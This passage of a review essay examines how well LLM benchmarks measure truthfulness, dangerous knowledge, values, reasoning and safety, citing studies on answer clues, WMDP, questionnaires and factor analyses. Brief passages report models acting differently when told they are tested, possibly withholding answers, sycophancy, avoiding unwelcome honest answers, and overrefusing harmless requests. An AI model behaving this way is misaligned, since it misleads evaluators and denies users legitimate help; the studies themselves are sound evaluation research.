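Namjoo and colleagues repaired the test by removing the pairs that most reinforced these patterns, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2 percent. The rankings of 14 open models on the full and cleaned sets had a correlation of 0.915, so the clues probably had little effect on the ranking. However, the cleaning targeted only six features, and a classifier that uses the meaning of the text might still find other clues.

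Other tests of truthfulness have cruder faults. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers, the correct answers average 2.3 words and the made-up ones 11.2. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from that part, so it has the same fault.

Even without clues to the answer, choosing the true option shows only that a model can recognise it. The same model might repeat the misconception to a user who already believes it. Answers in the model's own words test truthfulness more directly, and they need not be slow to mark. *TruthfulQA* reports that a version of GPT-3 trained to judge such answers agreed with human judgments 90 to 96 percent of the time.

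### Dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of four-option items on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Because publishing questions about the most dangerous information could help attackers, Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) wrote items on knowledge that leads up to that information, resembles it or forms part of it.

The WMDP paper claims that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. It does not claim that a high-scoring model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Researchers also use WMDP to test unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

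Li and colleagues checked whether the public items could stand in for more dangerous ones by using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public items, before and after unlearning. This supports using the public items' subject matter as a proxy. But both sets had the same format, so clues in the options could have raised both scores. Campbell and Fiske's approach would require a second method.

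In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology, and wanted to know how much of that knowledge the models still had. They found that always choosing the longest option on WMDP's biology items would score 46 percent. Three larger models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw only the options.

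The researchers made two new versions of the test. The first drops the 405 of 1,273 items that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on only about 20 items. The second version hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length. It has 1,076 items because the researchers excluded those that make no sense without the options, such as items with "all of the above".

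The table compares a model trained on the full text with one trained on filtered text. Guessing would score 25 percent throughout.

| Items | Full training text | Filtered training text |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| The 405 dropped items | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| The 868 remaining items | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| The 1,076 items with options hidden | 36.3% | about 25% |

Filtering removed 42 percent of the model's advantage over guessing on the original test, 51 percent on the 868 items, and nearly all of it when the options were hidden. Someone who had only the original test would conclude that most of the measurable knowledge had survived.

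However, dropping the 405 items removed some valid evidence along with the clues. The filtered model also scored 16.5 percentage points lower on those items. If they had measured only skill with the format, removing biology from the training text should have made little difference. The larger models had probably answered some of them by recognising which option was a true statement about biology, much as Ovcharov's models recognised plausible law.

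Hiding the options can also make the test underestimate a model's knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4 percent on the whole test but 46.3 percent with the options hidden. A model with enough knowledge to recognise an answer may do no better than chance when the options are hidden. In a decision about release, underestimating a model's knowledge is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The format even affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores when the options were visible, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when they were hidden. The researchers also attacked the filtered models by manipulating their internal activations, which raised scores on the items with visible options but did little to raise them on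 the others. They suspected that the attack had made the models better at answering multiple-choice questions without restoring any knowledge of biology.

A filtered model might also score low because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To test this, the researchers trained both models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Scores on the 868 items rose by about two points for each model, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

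None of these versions shows what a model can do with information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A low WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model with access to a search engine is safe.

### Values

Questionnaires about values have no answer key, so clues to the correct answer are not a problem. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found other faults in the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that researchers had often given to models. Respondents react to 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", by choosing one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers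 took a model's position as a sign of political leanings that might influence its users.

Ten of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had used prompts designed to make models choose an option. Without such a prompt, even the most compliant of ten models gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements, and four models gave no usable answers at all. In a sample of the unusable replies, 63 percent presented arguments for both sides. Some of the prompts the researchers used to force a choice included a warning that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose.

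They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to express their opinions in free text, such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 usually agreed when it chose an option but usually disagreed when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23. The writing prompts still included an instruction to take a clear stance, so the freedom to stay neutral doesn't explain the difference.

All of these reversals went from agreement to disagreement, so the models may have tended to agree with statements on a questionnaire, or to disagree with them in essays, whatever the subject. Their free answers were more right-wing and libertarian overall, but such a tendency could produce that shift if more of the reversed statements expressed left-wing or authoritarian views.

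Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of a statement, rather than how it "perceives" it, moved its score further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so their general direction was more stable than their exact position.

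Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models in the way people use them, varying the prompts, and limiting any conclusion to the situation tested. They tested models from 2023 and thought it plausible that later ones would be more stable.

### Whether stated choices predict behaviour

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they state with their decisions in detailed scenarios. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only modest agreement between answers to a values questionnaire and choices in scenarios, for people as well as models.

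The size of the gap depends partly on which answers the test allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time, and then ranked the same values by the models' choices in written dilemmas. When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" about the abstract values, they did so at least 48 percent of the time. Counting only their firm answers brought the two rankings closer together. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

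When the models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Forcing a choice had apparently made some nearly indifferent models appear to have firm priorities. Even the correlation of 0.7 is only between two sets of selected answers, because the models chose what to do in a story without having to do it.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers with the text they write. Twenty-five models each took the questionnaire 30 times. Its 300 items covered things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and the answers formed five highly reliable scales. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions.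 The models were better at describing how wordy they were, with a correlation of 0.40. Like the haberdasher test, the questionnaire gave consistent results without measuring what it was meant to measure.

More specific questions can predict behaviour better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, for example whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. The models then did the task in the same conversation. Across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), intentions and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40, about the same as in people, while a standard personality questionnaire predicted almost none of the behaviour.

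These models could still see their earlier answers when they did the task, and may have stayed consistent with them. When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy but remained for honesty. A developer who wants to know how a model will treat users needs results from separate conversations, because users don't start by giving the model a questionnaire. The correlations also describe how each model's answers and behaviour varied together under different settings, so they don't show that a developer could use such answers to find the least sycophantic of several models.

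Researchers can test values by making models act on their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to carry out the one they picked. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising lists, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, a tendency that a model might well not report if asked. *Social Priors* (2026) reused this design, but presented every pair in both orders and allowed models to decline both tasks. These changes address two known faults of forced choice. A preference between two listed tasks may still not predict what a model does when nobody offers it a choice.

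### The case for cheap tests

Multiple-choice tests of values remain popular because anyone can easily repeat them on many models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison, and presents its results only as positions on that test. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. This is convergent evidence, but it comes from similar methods. O'Brien and colleagues likewise defended multiple choice as standardised, scalable, and practical for models that haven't been trained to hold a conversation.

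This defence works best when a developer compares versions of one model using the same prompts. If an update makes the model more likely to agree that the rich pay too much tax and more likely to disagree that they pay too little, its stance has probably changed, at least on the questionnaire. If the update makes it more likely to agree with both statements, the model has only become more prone to agree. The developer can check this in minutes, then decide whether to pay for a study of what the model writes for users.

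Deciding whether to release a model takes more than a comparison, and the direction of the likely error matters. On WMDP, clues in the options can only make a model look more knowledgeable. A score near 25 percent with the options visible is therefore good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge being tested, provided that it isn't withholding answers. Li and colleagues checked for this by trying to read the answers from the internal activations of their unlearned models, and did only slightly better than chance. On TruthfulQA, a high score is reassuring, so such clues make a model look safer than it is.

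## What the pattern of model scores shows

Even a test without clues, wrong answer keys or forced choices may measure something other than what it is named for. Campbell and Fiske checked for this problem by comparing scores across several tests, and researchers can do the same with language models. Giving a dozen tests to the same hundred models is much easier than giving them to the same hundred pupils, but most benchmark developers have not taken advantage of this.

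### What developers offer as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. The team started with 46,114 papers, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read the 522, chose the final set, and recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored what it measured.

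| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The 53.4 percent figure is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want. Convergent evidence would come from comparing a benchmark with similar ones, and only about a third of the papers did this. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

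About 40 percent of the benchmarks used multiple choice, and 18.5 percent used nothing else. Even among the papers that defined their subject, nearly half chose one with a disputed meaning, such as harmlessness.

The lack of statistics matters most when scores are close. Suppose two models score 80 and 82 percent on a test of 500 items. If their errors are independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about four times in ten. A paper that reports only the two scores leaves this out.

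Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. The first is to define precisely what the benchmark measures and score each part of it separately. Another is to measure only what was defined. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, the developer should test separately whether models can follow the format. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the developer could ask questions that any model can answer and check whether the model picks the right letter.

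They also recommended choosing items that represent the whole subject and examining the limits of any items taken from elsewhere. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many evaluators use, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't measure how well the model handles large numbers.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

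A benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still support a smaller claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. One might make the smaller claim that the model can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, or the larger claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

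The first claim is about a criterion, something an evaluator can measure directly. The second is about a construct, so it needs evidence that Olympiad problems cover mathematical reasoning, that scores agree with other measures of it, and that the results hold in other settings. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues considered the linear algebra claim reasonable, but an evaluator can test it by giving the model the textbook problems.

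Such distinctions have legal consequences. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and developers of such models have extra obligations. A benchmark score alone is a criterion, but the Act uses it to help judge something that sounds much more like a construct.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) asked which theory of validity could support claims about constructs such as reasoning. Borsboom's theory requires the attribute to exist and to cause the scores. Freiesleben thought this too demanding for language models, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers studying models' internal workings have found mechanisms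 for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, but not for reasoning as a whole.

Freiesleben argued that Messick and Kane's approach helps a tester judge whether the evidence supports an interpretation, but doesn't help much in working out what "reasoning" means. Cronbach and Meehl's network does help with this, because it defines a construct by its relations to other things.

Freiesleben proposed starting with a network from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. The developer then works in four steps:

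1. Set out which tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and how reasoning relates to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check whether it correlates with the other capabilities as the network predicts. It should rise with working memory, for example, but have little to do with emotional intelligence.
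4. If the predictions fail, revise the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, replied that even a well-supported network doesn't show what will happen when people use a model. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of the items wrong on a multiple-choice law test, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 80 percent of the errors in its written drafts. Even if both studies are sound, a firm can't multiply these figures to conclude that only 2 percent of its work will contain an error, because the 10 percent describes options chosen on a test and nobody has measured how often the drafts contain errors.

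Reynolds therefore preferred Kane's approach for decisions about use, but accepted that a claim about reasoning itself may need a network. The two positions are compatible, because a developer who wants to call a benchmark a test of reasoning has to explain what reasoning is, while a law firm can test the model on the firm's own work without that explanation.

A stronger objection to Freiesleben comes from Borsboom and colleagues, who wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answered that if a real attribute causes the scores, it should produce the expected correlations, so checking for them is at least a necessary test. If there is no such attribute, the correlations still give some reason to describe models in the language of human psychology.

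This answer is convincing only if the predictions could easily have failed. Many abilities improve together as developers build larger models. Suppose scores on a test of reasoning and a test of emotional intelligence each correlate 0.7 with model size, and nothing else connects them. The two tests will then correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the prediction that emotional intelligence is unrelated to reasoning would fail even if both tests were valid. Model size could also produce the predicted link between reasoning and working memory, even if neither test measured what it was meant to.

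### Separating size from capability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to solve this problem by including model size in the analysis. Kearns used results for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as detecting sarcasm, following objects as people swap them, and working out dates.

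Earlier researchers had used factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error that belongs to that test alone. Others had predicted scores from the models' size. Kearns combined the two in what he called a structured capabilities model:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = (loading × capability, summed over all capabilities) + error.

The remainder term allows two models of the same size to differ in capability. The error term allows a test to have quirks, such as confusing instructions, without changing the estimate of any model's capability. The weight w and the loadings come from the data.

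Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100 percent. If B is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing, the transformed score depends on log((B − c)/(1 − B)). On a four-option test, a rise from 95 to 97.5 percent then counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 63 percent.

Without the transformation, and with size left out, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tests shared. Model size explained 47 percent of the differences in models' scores on that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was a stand-in for size, and thought the same of an "Artificial General Ability" that other researchers had found in data from the same leaderboard.

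| Analysis | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

In the table, the dominant factor disappeared once Kearns transformed the scores, whether or not he included size. The factor may instead have come largely from treating every percentage point as the same amount of ability.

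A factor that is linked with model size can still be real. Among children aged six to twelve, reading and arithmetic scores rise together because both improve with age, but the older children really can read better. Controlling for age would help show whether good readers are also good at arithmetic among children of the same age. Controlling for size likewise helps show whether capabilities go together among models of similar size. In Kearns's data they often do. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and removing the part that size could predict lowered it only to 0.48.

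The statistical model that included size did better than the one without it on two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worse on measures of fit alone. Kearns then tested whether capability estimates from the model with size could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. They did better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.47. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task.

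Two features of the data limit what these analyses can show. Many models on the leaderboard are closely related, so 4,395 models give much less information than 4,395 unrelated test takers would. An earlier study of the leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Also, all 19 tasks were multiple choice, and the letter the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Skill with this format could raise every score, and so raise the correlations between tasks, as it did for history and biology in the school example. Kearns acknowledged the restriction to multiple choice, but finding out how much it matters would require a comparison with written answers.

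### What safety benchmarks have in common

A model's safety is at least as hard to define as its reasoning. On September 1, 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method it used to look for the abilities behind safety scores. The method uses the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten on safety and six on general reasoning.

The method extends the item response model, which gives each test taker a single ability, to several abilities at once. A common form for two abilities is

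P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))).

P is the probability of a correct or safe answer. The model's two abilities are θ₁ and θ₂, and the weights a₁ and a₂ set how much the question depends on each. A higher d makes the question easier. Suppose model X is strong on safety and weak on reasoning (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1), model Y is the reverse, and d is 0.

| Question | a₁ | a₂ | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
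| Depends on safety | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Depends on reasoning | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Depends on both | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of question, both models would average 50 percent, and nobody could tell from the totals that they have opposite strengths.

The program looks for groups of questions that the same models tend to get right, without being told which questions are about safety. The researchers then examine the questions to name the abilities. Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it called safety and general reasoning, and found them again each time it repeated the analysis.

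Several benchmarks did not fit their usual labels. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, grouped mainly with reasoning benchmarks. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A wrong answer may reflect the stereotype that old people can't use phones, or a failure to track who did what. Kearns mentions an earlier factor analysis of 29 models that also grouped BBQ with reasoning tasks.

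WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, was related to reasoning in the opposite direction. Ai2 counts failing to give the dangerous answer as safe, so models that reason better look less safe. A model could improve its score by becoming worse at biology. This scoring is reasonable if the score is meant to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but not if someone averages it with other tests and calls the result a measure of good behaviour.

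Some benchmarks measured a mix of the two abilities. In WildJailbreak, scores on harmful requests correlated with safety, while scores on harmless requests that look suspicious correlated with reasoning. In HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, scores on questions about phishing and similar crimes correlated with safety much more strongly than scores on requests for copyrighted song lyrics did.

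Part of this pattern could come from the test format. BBQ, WMDP and several of the reasoning benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, while models answer HarmBench's requests in their own words. Skill at choosing options might therefore be part of why BBQ and WMDP scores are related to reasoning scores. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the reasoning benchmarks include MATH, where models write their answers, and the harmless WildJailbreak requests aren't multiple choice either.

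An evaluator could swap the grandfather and the grandson in the story to find out whether a low BBQ score reflects bias or poor reasoning. A model that just loses track of who is who should fail about equally often on both versions, while a biased model should fail mainly when the stereotyped answer is wrong.

### How many kinds of safety there are

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and found three factors instead of two. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for factors behind those abilities, using the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models, and three together explained 77 percent. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

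The result doesn't contradict Ai2's. Their suite had no benchmarks of general reasoning, so the analysis was unlikely to find a reasoning factor. The analysis did show why a single safety score can mislead. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on another benchmark, with a correlation of about −0.7 between the two scores. A developer could raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

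The three factors also match how the researchers scored the answers. Language models judged the answers for all four benchmarks in the refusal group, a program that searches for particular words scored both in the contextual-harm group, and smaller trained programs scored both in the truthfulness group. Campbell and Fiske would have suspected that these shared scoring methods produced the factors, and the study can't rule this out because the researchers didn't score any benchmark in two ways. The strong opposition between refusing harmful and harmless requests is harder to explain this way, since the same kind of judge scored both.

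A single benchmark may measure more than one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that models' answers to HarmBench didn't fit one general tendency to refuse harmful requests. It also warned that such an analysis can show that one dimension is too few without identifying the others.

An evaluator can sometimes tell from the pattern of answers that a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unusual pattern, even if its total score is normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, in some cases only on certain topics or when a particular phrase appeared. Their check for unusual patterns caught at least 80 percent of these selective cases, at a setting that also flags 10 percent of ordinary models. If five models in 100 behaved this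 way, the check would catch four of them and wrongly flag nine or ten others, so a flag is a reason to investigate. A model that is more cautious on every item has no unusual pattern, so the evaluator needs its earlier results to notice the change.

### Four Spanish examinations

All of these analyses compare models with one another. To interpret a model's score as they would a person's, researchers also need to know whether the test works the same way for both. Spain uses four similar multiple-choice examinations to select candidates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, and detailed results are available for each item. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave models the 839 valid items from the January 2026 examinations.

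The study tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 configurations. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 94.8 percent of the items correctly. The average human candidate got 65.3 percent in medicine, 55.9 percent in nursing and 61.3 percent in pharmacy.

The researchers then compared item facility, the share of test takers who answer an item correctly, between people and models. For people, they calculated it among candidates who gave an answer, and for models, across the 12 configurations. If the same items were hard for both, the items should rank in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.40 on the 828 items with complete data.

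A perfect correlation was impossible because all 12 configurations got the same 668 of the 828 items right. Those items are tied in difficulty for the models, however much their difficulty varies for people. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if models found the same items difficult as people do but were better at all of them by the same amount.

Suppose a model has such a uniform advantage, and its odds of answering any item correctly are 20 times a candidate's. If 20 percent of candidates get an item right, their odds are 1 to 4, so the model's odds are 5 to 1, or 83 percent. If half of the candidates get an item right, the model gets it right 95 percent of the time. The model does better than the candidates on both items, but the item that is harder for them is also harder for the model.

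The researchers set the advantage to match the models' actual average and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, and no run gave one as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 items that all the configurations would get right but fewer than half of the candidates would, whereas the actual number was 147. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they changed the size of the advantage or the assumptions about guessing.

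Examiners can usually expect a candidate who answers the hardest questions to know the basic material too, because questions that are hard for one candidate tend to be hard for others. Difficulty for people is a poorer guide to difficulty for models. For example, a rare fact that few candidates have had time to learn may be no harder for a model than a common one. A model that scores 94.8 percent is therefore not simply like a candidate who is slightly better than the best ones.

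But the low correlation doesn't show whose scores measure professional knowledge less well. Candidates may miss some questions because they are tired or read too quickly, which has little to do with medicine. If models avoid those mistakes, the items will be hard for people and easy for models even though the models' answers are better evidence of knowledge. The results also don't rule out that people and models draw on one kind of ability, since the simulation tested only a uniform advantage.

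### What the examinations leave uncertain

The ceiling is one reason for caution, because nearly all the information about which items models find hard comes from the 160 that at least one configuration missed. On those items, the correlation was 0.34. The simulation accounted for the ceiling, so the ceiling alone can't explain the gap between 0.40 and 0.63. A harder examination might give a different correlation, and would also better distinguish the best models from one another.

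The 12 configurations are four models with different settings, and models from the same company may share training data. If each configuration independently had a 95 percent chance of answering an item correctly, all 12 would be right 54 percent of the time. If the settings made no difference, there would be only four separate answers, and all four would be right 81 percent of the time. Related models can therefore all answer an item correctly more often than 12 independent test takers would, which may account for some of the 147 items. The correlation also depended on the choice of models. It was 0.39 for the Claude configurations and 0.31 for those of GPT-5.2.

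Some of the models' difficulties came from the way the researchers gave the test. On 24 of the nursing and pharmacy items, they withheld an image that candidates could see, and the models got 71.2 percent of these right, compared with 95.1 percent of the other items in those examinations. Errors caused by missing images make the models' order of difficulty less like people's for an irrelevant reason. But the missing images can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was only 0.30 in medicine, where the models did receive the images. It was highest, at 0.49, in psychology, which had no images.

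Each configuration took the examinations only once, so nobody knows how much its answers would change on a second attempt. Some questions, or very similar ones, may also have been in the models' training data, which could make them easy for models regardless of how hard they were for human candidates.

The study found less evidence of the shortcuts described earlier. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But models did no better on items where such clues pointed to the right answer than on other items that people found equally hard. Scores were so close to the maximum, though, that there was little room for a difference to appear.

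When models were wrong, they chose the wrong option most popular with human candidates 63.7 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent, and choosing them in the same proportions as the candidates did would give 64.9 percent. So different items were hard for models than for people, but when models missed an item, they tended to choose the same wrong answers as people. The models may reproduce people's misconceptions, or the options may be plausible to anyone who doesn't know the answer.

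Every item that at least 80 percent of candidates got right was also answered correctly by at least half of the configurations. This offers limited reassurance, because the simulation predicted it too and a written examination for health professionals contains few of the tasks on which models do surprisingly badly. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an analysis from September 2026 that puts people and models on the same scales, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Experts writing questions to separate well-prepared candidates are unlikely to include such tasks, because nearly every candidate would get them right.
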